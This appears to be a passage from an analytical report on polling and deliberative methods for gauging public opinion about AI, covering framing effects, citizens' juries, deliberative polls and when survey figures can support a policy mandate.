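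Real curves may be less smooth. In the 2022 drone experiment, a modest safety advantage produced almost all of the rise in support for the autonomous drone. A pollster who tested only equal risks and a very large difference would not have learned that a modest advantage was enough to change most people's choice. In the welfare experiments, preferences changed steadily with speed and accuracy. Pollsters therefore can't reliably infer the shape of the curve in one case from its shape in another.

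This method needs a lot of people. With 200 per version, each figure in the invented table has a margin of error of about 7 points. Near the first crossing, that is equivalent to 1.7 percentage points of error rate. Fitting one smooth curve to all six results would reduce this uncertainty, provided the real curve is smooth. Asking everyone all 12 questions would need fewer people, but they would probably pay more attention to the figures, as people did to the stakes in the studies by Nussberger and colleagues. A curve also can't correct for people disbelieving the stated error rate. If they assume the true rate is double, the real crossing points are at about 11% and 22%.

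### Giving respondents both sides

The University of Maryland's summer 2025 survey presented several other policies in the same way as the treaty on autonomous weapons. Its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, took respondents about 20 minutes. For AI programs that make decisions about loans, hiring, benefits and medical cover, the sequence was as follows.

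1. Respondents read what AI is, what it does well and what worries people about it. They also marked how much they had already heard.
2. They read that a government can act after a product has caused harm or try to prevent the harm in advance.
3. They read a proposal that new programs of this kind must pass tests, run by the government or an independent body, before general use.
4. They rated ten arguments, alternately for and against, as convincing or unconvincing.
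5. They read the proposal again, rated it from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), and finally chose "favor" or "oppose".

Each argument for testing convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents, and each argument against it convinced between 59% and 69%. The argument that an AI program had wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud convinced 84%, and the argument that existing laws can deal with such problems convinced 62%, so at least 46% must have found both convincing. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

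Even after all that information, the answer format made a difference. On the scale from 0 to 10, 70% rated the proposal above 5, and 15% chose exactly 5, which the questionnaire labelled "just tolerable". In the next question, 79% of the same people favoured the proposal. If those above and below 5 kept their positions, about three in five of those who chose 5 went on to favour it. A politician could quote either 70% or 79% as the level of support.

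The results have been fairly stable. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), support for testing had been 81% in March 2024, and support for auditing programs already in use went from 77% to 78%. Such small changes make it less likely that people were making up answers on the spot. But a slanted briefing would also produce similar answers each time. The survey had no comparison group that answered without the briefing, so it can't show how the briefing affected people's answers.

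Experts from both sides reviewed the text, yet some of it still favours the proposal. The description of the tests compares them with the tests that new drugs must pass. Supporters use the same comparison as an argument, and one of the opposing arguments is that AI programs "are nothing like new drugs". The order of the arguments also favoured supporters. Their arguments came first on testing, though an opposing argument came last, and on the weapons treaty they came both first and last. Randomising the order would have been an easy improvement.

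The program took more care than most pollsters to remove careless respondents. It asked people what they had done in the past week and disqualified those who claimed something absurd, such as winning an Olympic gold medal or getting a licence to operate a submarine. It also dropped anyone who went through the first part at about three times the average reading speed. This screening makes the answers more thoughtful but less typical of how the public would respond to a headline or a ballot paper.

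### Citizens' juries

Citizens' juries involve much more than reading arguments alone for 20 minutes. A small group chosen to resemble the population hears witnesses and debates for several days, then votes. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues studied two such juries, in Manchester and Coventry (*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). Each jury had 18 members, who received £500 each for five days.

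The organisers selected the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to match the English population on traits such as age, gender and education. They also tried to match the public's existing views on automated decisions made without human intervention. Jurors heard experts explain AI, questioned them and discussed four uses in small groups. They then voted on which of three systems organisations should use. The table gives the number of votes for each.

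| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In health, nearly all jurors chose better accuracy over an explanation. One group compared getting a kidney to winning a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was always one best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help offenders change and let people challenge a biased decision.

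Asking jurors to choose between systems gave a different impression from asking them what matters. For kidney matching, 13 jurors thought it at least fairly important that a patient receive an explanation, but 33 chose the system that gave none. Van der Veer and colleagues also mention a survey in which 88% of physicians preferred explainable AI. Those physicians didn't have to give up any accuracy to get it, which may explain part of the contrast with the juries.

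With identical materials and facilitators, jurors in the two cities voted similarly on three of the four uses. On recruitment, Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. So even after deliberation, a jury's verdict can depend on who takes part and how the discussion goes. The difference between medicine and hiring looks more reliable, because Hunsicker and colleagues later found a difference in the same direction in an online survey, without the juries' five days of evidence.

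The choice of witnesses may have exaggerated that difference in the juries. For the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other scenarios, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems rather than be subject to them. A job applicant whom a computer had rejected without giving a reason might have persuaded more jurors to vote for explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may have affected the votes.

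### Deliberative polls on AI agents

Deliberative polling tries to combine discussion with a larger sample. Organisers survey a group that resembles the public, give it balanced information and time for discussion, then survey it again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) credits the method to the political scientist James Fishkin. It summarises research by Fishkin and others which found that average opinions often change substantially, that participants learn facts, and that they can become less polarised on complex policy questions.

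Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several of these events on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for their users. The latest took place in November 2025 with 503 people in the United States and India. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal helped organise it. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes online group discussions, question sessions with experts, and briefing materials that academics and nonprofits had checked for balance.

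Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses when there were safeguards, such as the user having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) presents this as greater openness to "agent autonomy", but an agent that needs a person's final approval isn't making an autonomous decision. The participants accepted something closer to a supervised system, which people in ordinary polls also prefer. Neither summary gives before-and-after percentages, so we can't tell how much the discussion changed participants' minds.

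An earlier forum shows the changes more clearly. In October 2024, Meta and the Stanford lab brought together about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants read background material and a list of drawbacks and benefits before discussing 19 proposals. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that several opinions moved in AI's favour. More people agreed that agents help people become creative, and fewer agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. But fewer thought AI would make people feel less lonely. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

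The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that another 1,033 people answered both surveys without taking part in the discussions. Anthis and colleagues' study of AI representatives lacked this kind of control group. Comparing participants with the control group can't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the briefing, because the control group had neither.

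The most relevant of these events to autonomous decisions was a US deliberation in October 2025 on Colorado's law about decision-making algorithms in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants and 273 controls from across the country, plus 52 participants and 67 controls in Colorado. A simple comparison of the two groups after the event would have a margin of error of about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Comparing each person's answers before and after can reduce that margin, but only large effects would be detectable in Colorado.

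*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll with a control group, conducted outside the United States, on using AI in decisions about refugee placement, welfare-to-work programmes and parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. This may be because the organisers supplied better arguments in favour of them. The rise in support also doesn't show that answers came to depend less on the question, because an opinion can change a great deal and still depend on how someone asks about it.

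Results also depend on who agrees to attend. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion, and expected a worse one, when AI performed tasks such as moderating. The Stanford forum in November 2025 used an AI-assisted platform. If people who distrust AI were more likely to stay away, the organisers would have lost some of the participants they most needed.

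### Whether competing arguments reduce framing effects

To test whether discussion makes answers depend less on wording, researchers have to give people different wordings and see whether discussion narrows the gap between their answers. Druckman did this in *Political Preference Formation* (2004) for equivalence framing, which describes the same outcome in different ways, such as saying that a programme will save 200 of 600 people from a disease or that 400 of the 600 will die.

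People who read only one version showed the usual framing effects. The effects shrank sharply, and often disappeared, among participants who also read the opposite version and among those who discussed the problem in small groups whose members had read different versions. Discussion reduced the effects less when everyone in the group had read the same version.

Druckman and Nelson had found something similar for emphasis framing in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). People read an article on campaign finance that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests, and which one they read affected their opinions. The effect disappeared among people who then talked with readers of the other article, but persisted in groups where everyone had read the same one.

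Neither experiment was about AI, and real campaigns last longer than a laboratory session. Still, the results suggest an easy way to improve polls. A question can describe a system as "right in 96% of cases and wrong in 4%", so that respondents have no reason to react to only one of the two figures. To counter emphasis framing, a question would have to include real competing considerations, such as a faster decision and the lack of a human reader.

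The results also suggest a limit to deliberation, because participants in a forum usually all read the same briefing. If it leaves out an important objection and none of them thinks of it, they are in much the same position as Druckman's groups whose members had all read the same version.

### Who sets the agenda

Critics can object that deliberation only moves framing from the wording of a question to the agenda, the briefing and the choice of experts. The Stanford forums offer some evidence for this. One of the two questions for the 2024 forum was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", which takes for granted that agents should be proactive. After discussing it, fewer participants thought that more proactive agents were intrusive. Those who changed their minds may have learned that their fears were exaggerated, or got used to the premise.

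The companies in the 2025 forum wanted feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Companies have good reason to ask about decisions they face, but people might care more about a question the industry isn't considering, such as whether agents should handle medical tasks at all. The problem extends beyond this forum, since Malkin and Alnemr have examined deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

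Organisers have partial answers to this objection. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing for the 2025 forum. In the 2024 forum, experts answered questions from the small groups, so participants could raise things the briefing had missed. An independent panel checked the British juries' scenarios and witness briefs for bias, and the researchers who analysed the jurors' reasons had no part in designing or running the juries. The organisers also published the materials, so outsiders can notice the imbalance between the health witnesses and the others. Whoever writes a one-line poll also sets an agenda, but outsiders have much less material to inspect.

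These safeguards make slant easier to spot and probably reduce it, but the organiser still chooses the topic. Giving participants more power over the proposals helps somewhat. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, people could add their own statements, although the organisers removed some of them. A public body can also ask a broader question than a company would. Snohomish County in Washington State asked how its government should use AI, and 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on the question. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

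Organisers could measure the effect of their choices by applying the split-ballot method to the whole event. They would randomly assign participants to two forums on the same policy. Supporters of autonomous decisions would prepare the briefing and pick the experts for one forum, and opponents would do so for the other. If the two forums reached similar conclusions, the objection would be much weaker. If they didn't, the difference would show roughly how much the organisers' choices can affect the conclusions. Running both forums would cost about twice as much as running one, and each group would need to be much larger than a jury of 18.

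## When survey results can count as a mandate

A mandate is a claim that the public has authorised a particular decision or policy. Suppose 65% of respondents say a benefits agency may let an AI system reject applications. The agency could treat this as permission to use the system. A rejected applicant could reply that the agency got 65% only because it worded the question in a way that favoured the system.

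### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can extend the claimant's reply to surveys in general:

1. A policy has a mandate only if the public prefers it to the alternatives.
2. People who have a preference express the same one whichever of two equivalent descriptions they read.
3. Survey answers change between equivalent descriptions.
4. Survey answers therefore don't reveal preferences, and they can't authorise a policy.

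Bartels (2003), in *Is "Popular Rule" Possible?*, defends a version of this argument, citing these experiments among others. He writes that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". Someone may sympathise with poor people and also resent paying for those who could work. Both attitudes are real, but they don't give that person a settled view on how much the government should spend. On this account, better wording could not reveal the public's true opinion, because the public doesn't have one.

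| Survey | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 36% would let communist reporters work in the US | 73% would, after a question about American reporters in Russia |
| Mid-1970s | 44–48% would "not allow" a communist to give a speech | About half as many would "forbid" it |
| 1984–1986 | 20–25% said the country spent too little on "welfare" | 63–65% said so about "assistance to the poor" |

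Binding votes can have the same problem. In 1997, Houston held a referendum on its affirmative action programmes. Polls suggested that voters would agree to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment", but the city council reworded the question to ask about banning affirmative action, and 55% voted no. The legal effect would have been the same under either wording.

Two other political scientists explained why answers change so easily. In the 1960s, Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave in interviews two years apart. On some issues, so many had switched sides without any clear pattern that he concluded they had no real opinion. AI pollsters also worry about these "non-attitudes". John Zaller later argued that most people have several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind.

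The two explanations have different consequences for a mandate. Someone who answers at random about automated parole decisions hasn't authorised anything. Someone who approves when thinking of biased judges and disapproves when thinking of faulty software has two genuine concerns that a parole board ought to address, but hasn't decided which matters more.

### Testing the argument

People can authorise someone else to decide without having a preference about the decision itself, as patients often do with surgeons. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI. In the survey, 62% wanted the federal government to set safety standards for the most advanced systems, while 24% preferred to leave this to the companies. A respondent could sensibly choose the government without knowing what the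 standards should be. Such an answer could support a mandate for the government to set standards, but not for any particular standard.

The sceptic also has a demanding standard for what counts as a preference. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, treat a preference as a judgment between options that is stable enough to act on but can still change with circumstances and new facts. By that definition, people can have a preference even if their answers are not perfectly consistent. A patient might refuse an operation that kills half of those who have it, however the surgeon describes the risk, but her answer about an operation that 90% survive might depend on the description. She would still have a clear preference about the first operation, even though she has none about the second.

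There is less evidence that equivalent descriptions change people's answers about AI than Bartels's examples would suggest. Hunsicker and colleagues found that describing performance as an accuracy rate or an error rate had a small effect on trust and no significant effect on which system people chose. Most of the large differences in surveys about AI came from changing the task, the comparator or the facts. However, researchers have rarely tested equivalent descriptions in questions about whether to allow autonomous decisions, so they may still find large effects there.

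Surveys can sometimes settle a claim about majority support even when wording changes the results. In the 1970s experiments, fewer than half of Americans wanted to stop a communist from speaking, whether the question said "forbid" or "not allow". A government that claimed majority support for a ban would have been wrong under both wordings. Bartels sees no sensible way to decide which result is the true one, but we can reject the government's claim without deciding. Spending on the poor is a harder case, because the majority changes sides with the name of the programme, so neither side could claim a mandate from those surveys.

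Random answers distort a poll's total less than one might expect. Suppose 30 people in 100 answer at random, and 56 of the other 70 support a rule. The poll will show about 71% support (the 56 plus half of the 30), compared with 80% among those with an opinion, so the majority shrinks but is not reversed. Page and Shapiro, who studied many hundreds of US surveys from 1935 to the late 1980s, argued that the public as a whole can have stable, reasonable preferences even when many individuals don't. This is a better reply to Converse than to Bartels, because random errors cancel out, whereas a slanted question pushes people in the same direction.

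Recent totals on AI regulation have been fairly steady. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a panel of US adults in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change smaller than the sampling error. But Converse's test concerns individuals, and the totals would show the same three-point change if 15% of the panel had switched to "too little" and 12% had switched away from it.

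### Why the answers shifted

Whether a shift in support undermines a preference depends on what caused it. The clearest problem is a shift between equivalent descriptions, such as an accuracy rate and an error rate, because people who switch have no settled view about the system. But the doubt applies only to those people. If support is 70% under the first description and 62% under the second, the share who support the system under both is 62% minus those who support it only under the second. A split-ballot experiment can't measure that group, but asking the same people both questions some weeks apart could.

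Shifts in support that follow relevant facts are usually a good sign. In the 2022 drone experiment, support for the autonomous drone rose from 14% to 62% when people read that it was less likely than the piloted one to hit civilians. Most of those people probably already wanted fewer civilian deaths, and the information changed their view of which drone would cause fewer. Answers that stayed the same whatever the error rate would be harder to call a judgment about the weapon. A government still couldn't use the 62% to justify a drone that made more mistakes than the one in the question.

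One-sided emphasis is harder to classify, because the consideration is real but someone chose to raise it. The question about American reporters in Russia reminded people of fairness between countries. Bartels suspects that most observers would find the resulting 73% more legitimate than the 36%, since it reflects an additional consideration that people care about. But pollsters can't mention every relevant consideration, and he knows of no rule for choosing among them.

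A claim to a mandate can stand without such a rule if it meets a more modest test, that the majority remains after people hear the best opposing arguments. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of the June survey, shows why this test matters. Eight questions described a proposal and gave an argument for and against it, and support ranged from 55% to 71%. Three others presented a statement with no opposing argument, and agreement ranged from 82% to 86%. The statements may simply have expressed more popular ideas, but because the two ranges don't overlap, comparing a figure from one group with a figure from the other would be misleading.

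Druckman (2001) traces the view that framing effects make citizens incompetent to the assumptions that people rely on arbitrary information and that politicians often use frames to manipulate them. The first assumption fits a change from "forbid" to "not allow" quite well, but not a change in the risk to civilians. Emphasis becomes manipulation when it misleads people or when they never hear the other side. Stressing the absence of a human decision-maker is ordinary politics when a campaigner does it in a televised debate, but a pollster who does it in the only sentence respondents read has much more control over the result.

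### Debate, representation and elections

Defenders of public opinion can point out that people rarely hear only one side in real politics. Druckman's experiments support their case, since framing effects shrank when people saw the opposite version. Bartels had doubted that discussion would help, and asked whether moderators could reconcile people's views on "forbidding" and "not allowing".

Public debate does not guarantee consistent survey answers. Americans had argued about abortion for decades by 1996, when about 40% of respondents in a US survey said that a woman should "always" be able to obtain an abortion by personal choice. A year later, 39% of that group favoured a proposed ban on certain late-term abortions. Few people have heard any debate about an AI system that decides on housing benefit, so a poll on it would reflect even less public debate.

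Disch (2011) rejects the idea that people should form their preferences before politics starts. Researchers who expect politicians to respond to existing preferences worry about democracy when they find that preferences depend on context. Disch attributes this dilemma to the researchers' expectation, not to a defect in mass politics. On her account, representatives help to create preferences by making claims about what people want and winning support for those claims. She judges legitimacy by reflexivity, meaning roughly that the political system encourages people to challenge the claims others make on their behalf.

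That is a good defence of opinions that people form by listening to parties and campaigners. It applies much less to most polls, because respondents can't challenge a pollster's question and rarely learn what anyone did with their answers. The Polis process that Anthropic used in 2023 did somewhat better, since participants could add their own statements, but they had no vote on the final list of principles.

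Another reply is that elections, the usual source of mandates, reveal even less than surveys about which policies people want. Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, examined the claim that winning an election authorises a president's policies. Winning gives a president legal power, but the claim also requires that a majority chose the winner because they wanted those policies, and ballots record people's choice of candidate without their reasons. Dahl cites Stanley Kelley's research on the landslides of 1964 and 1972, which found that no more than 21% of respondents gave any one of the winner's major policies as a reason for liking him or his party.

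Kelley thought surveys could fill the gap in election results by asking voters for their reasons. Dahl accepted that a well-grounded claim to a mandate might be possible, but only after a complex analysis that would probably give presidents little support. So anyone who dismisses all survey evidence because of framing must also dismiss nearly every claim that an election endorsed a policy. Dahl would have accepted that consequence, since he thought such claims usually deserved scorn.

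Dahl concludes that winning an election gives a president the "legitimate authority, right, and opportunity" to seek the adoption of policies by constitutional means. Surveys give nobody that authority. An elected minister can cite a poll as evidence of how people want her to use powers she already has. Voters have given no such powers to a company that trains chatbots, so even a perfect survey would give it only evidence of what people want.

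Kelley also set conditions for a policy mandate, including stable views and more than a bare majority. His 21% figure suggests that people must also care about the policy. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered US voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. People can hold sincere opinions about a low-priority issue, but a politician who ignored those opinions might lose few votes.

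### What each claim can withstand

People use surveys to support several kinds of claim, some of which are much more vulnerable to question framing than others. The table lists them from least to most vulnerable.

| Claim | How much framing it can withstand |
|---|---|
| Which side has the majority | Any shift smaller than half the lead |
| How options rank | A change of alternatives, if every pairing gives the same order |
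| How large the majority is | Very little, so a range is safer than a single figure |
| What error rate is acceptable | Almost none, unless the question fixes the type of error and the comparator |
| What specific rule people want | Almost none, unless people have compared the actual rules |

The limit is half the lead because each point that a new wording moves from support to opposition narrows the lead by two points. The one-point gap in Ipsos' 2025 question about AI products disappears when half a point moves. A lead of 86% to 9% disappears only when (86 − 9)/2 = 38.5 points move. No randomised test of AI wording in YouGov's 2023 survey produced a shift close to that size, but changing "welfare" to "assistance to the poor" shifted responses by about 40 points, so wording could erase even a lead that large.

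A claim to a mandate is stronger when different pollsters keep finding the same majority, as in Roser's comparison of five US surveys. On international cooperation on AI, by contrast, two polls got different results from Republicans. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. In the AI Policy Institute's survey a month later, 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 33% opposed it. The samples differed, and people can support cooperation while preferring independence. But a politician who said that Republican voters want international standards, or that they don't, would be relying on one pollster's choice of question.

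People's ranking of policies can stay the same even when the percentage supporting each one changes with the question. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to compare three approaches to advanced AI in pairs. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for the ban was therefore 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. The two results are consistent, because anyone who ranks standards first, the ban second and no regulation last will choose the ban over no regulation but standards over the ban.

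A similar set of questions about local data centres gave a weaker result. Voters preferred a ban on new centres to unregulated ones by 57% to 21%, but preferred regulated centres to a ban by 47% to 38%. That nine-point lead is just outside the survey's margin of error for a gap between two answers, which is about 8 points. The description of regulated centres also mentioned retraining for workers, which probably made them more attractive. The survey is much better evidence that few voters want data centres without AI rules than that most would accept one with rules.

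Showing that a policy lacks a mandate is often easier than showing that it has one. The option without AI-specific regulation lost every pairing and never got more than 21%. Bartels mentions the political scientist William Riker's view that democracy offers the public an occasional veto over politicians instead of popular rule. A survey can't legally veto anything, but consistent opposition across many wordings is good evidence against a claim of public support.

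Conjoint experiments can also test how people rank priorities. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Participants read about benefits and risks before each topic. Aiming for safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. That was about four times the effect of putting governments rather than companies in charge, or of making rules international rather than national. Proposals aimed at safety were preferred in every country, although the result in China could have been due to chance.

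The countries disagreed on who should be in charge. People in China, Germany, the UK and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents wanted national rules, while Americans were divided between national and international ones. The study therefore offers some support for a global mandate to put safety first, but much less for one to create an international regulator.

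The size of a majority is far less reliable than its direction. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found 59%, 65% and 71% support for three versions of testing or reviewing advanced AI before release. In the same month, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support among US adults for independent review before deployment. Verasight's published results include no undecided respondents, whereas 15% to 18% of respondents to the AI Policy Institute's questions weren't sure. Excluding those respondents raises the AI Policy Institute's figures to 72%, 77% and 85%. The missing "not sure" option may therefore explain a good part of the difference.

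The AI Policy Institute reports that support for oversight ranges from 59% to 78% across eight "framings". Publishing a range is good practice, but this one doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the eight questions ask about different policies, from national security tests to mandatory standards. The report mentions split-sample experiments, but the published results don't give separate group sizes for these questions. The range shows that several forms of oversight are popular, but not how much support for any one of them depends on its wording.

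Survey answers about acceptable error rates depend even more on how the question is framed. The Swedish public was much stricter about missed emergencies than about unnecessary referrals, so an agency that asked only about referrals could report that people will tolerate a system that makes fairly frequent errors. An acceptable error rate can guide policy only if the agency applies it to the same type of error, and compares the system with the same alternative, as in the survey question.

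Specific rules often involve choices that respondents haven't considered. In the February and March interviews covered by Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a clear majority thought the government had done too little, but 33% weren't sure whether the federal or state governments should lead on AI regulation. People can want more regulation without knowing who should write it, so a legislator who treated their answer as support for a particular federal bill would be guessing at the views of a third of respondents.

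### Conditional mandates

If certain facts would change people's minds, a pollster can write them into the policy as conditions. For example, the survey could ask whether people would accept an AI system deciding benefit claims if its errors stay below a limit and a human official can hear appeals. If either condition fails, the survey is no longer evidence of public support. This suits autonomous decisions well because a system's performance may change long after the survey.

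To claim that survey results show a mandate, a pollster needs to know whether support depends on the conditions under which the AI system would operate. In a hypothetical survey, the pollster could randomly divide 2,000 people into four groups of 500 and have each group read about a different version of the system.

| | A human hears appeals | No appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors suspend the system if errors exceed 4% | 62% | 47% |
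| No limit on errors | 51% | 33% |

The margin of error for each figure is about 4 points, so only the version with both conditions has clear majority support. If the government later abolished appeals to save money, it could no longer cite the 62%. It also couldn't assume that appeals matter in every case, since they made no detectable difference in Dong and colleagues' British study.

The error limit must also specify which errors count and who measures them. It may have to apply separately to minorities, since their error rate can be much higher even when the overall rate is low. An appeal may be worth little if the official has two minutes to review each case. Respondents who approve of "human appeals" probably imagine someone who reads the file and can change the decision.

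Some survey questions include a condition but don't measure what people would accept once it is met. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". This doesn't show that 82% would welcome such systems afterwards, since some respondents may want nobody to build them at all and have agreed because the statement at least delays it. A second question, asking whether companies should go ahead once they had demonstrated control, would separate these people from the conditional supporters.

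Some conditions are also easier to check than others. In the same survey, half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law, although people might disagree about whether a weak one should count. There is no agreed test for "demonstrate they can control them," so companies and their critics could both claim public support.

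### Two polls that found 86%

Two American polls in 2026 each found 86% support for a safety measure, but the figures can't support the same claims. Quinnipiac University ran one of them in September with its schools of business and of computing and engineering. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), the poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. In Quinnipiac's release, 86% support requiring AI developers to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% oppose it.

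The phrase about slower development gives people a reason to say no, which makes the result more convincing than support for safety alone. The direction also matches other surveys, including a 2025 Gallup finding that Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and security even if development slowed. A politician could fairly say that most Americans want developers to meet safety standards and would accept some delay.

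The question didn't say how long the delay would be, and people who would accept six months might refuse five years. It also left out competition with China. In the same poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people would rank this against safety. An AP-NORC poll from October gives some indication. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to trade one for the other.

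The 86% figure also doesn't show who respondents think should write the standards or what should happen to a company that fails them. The day before Quinnipiac published its results, President Trump announced an agreement in which AI companies would accept voluntary measures, including safety assessments by third parties. Quinnipiac had described a requirement, so its result can't be counted as support for a voluntary scheme. It can't be counted as support for government licensing either, because standards can be compulsory without each model needing permission.

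The AI Policy Institute designed and ran a survey on 10 and 11 June, using online opt-in panels. One item read, "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Voters could agree, disagree or say they weren't sure; 86% agreed and 6% disagreed. Agreement was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans.

The statement as written gives people little reason to disagree. It mentions no drawbacks, and "guaranteed" suggests that the switch would always work. An opponent could have pointed out that hackers might use it, or that a hospital might depend on the system when someone turned it off. Most voters still very likely want some way to shut down powerful AI, since 40 points would have to move before the lead disappeared. But nobody has tested how many voters would change their answer after hearing those objections.

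The off-switch result is weaker support for a specific rule than Quinnipiac's. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the question didn't specify a mechanism. A shutdown could mean restricting access to specialised chips, withdrawing a model from its users or cutting the power to a data centre, and each would affect different people. The question also didn't specify who could order a shutdown, so supporters of a law that let the president switch off a company's model could cite the same 86% as supporters of a law that left the decision to the company.

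Neither poll measured whether people would accept decisions by an AI system that met the standards or had the switch. Someone who wants brakes on every driverless lorry may still not want those lorries on the road. An agency could not use either figure as permission to let AI decide benefit claims. It would need a survey whose question specified the claims, the error rate and the right of appeal.
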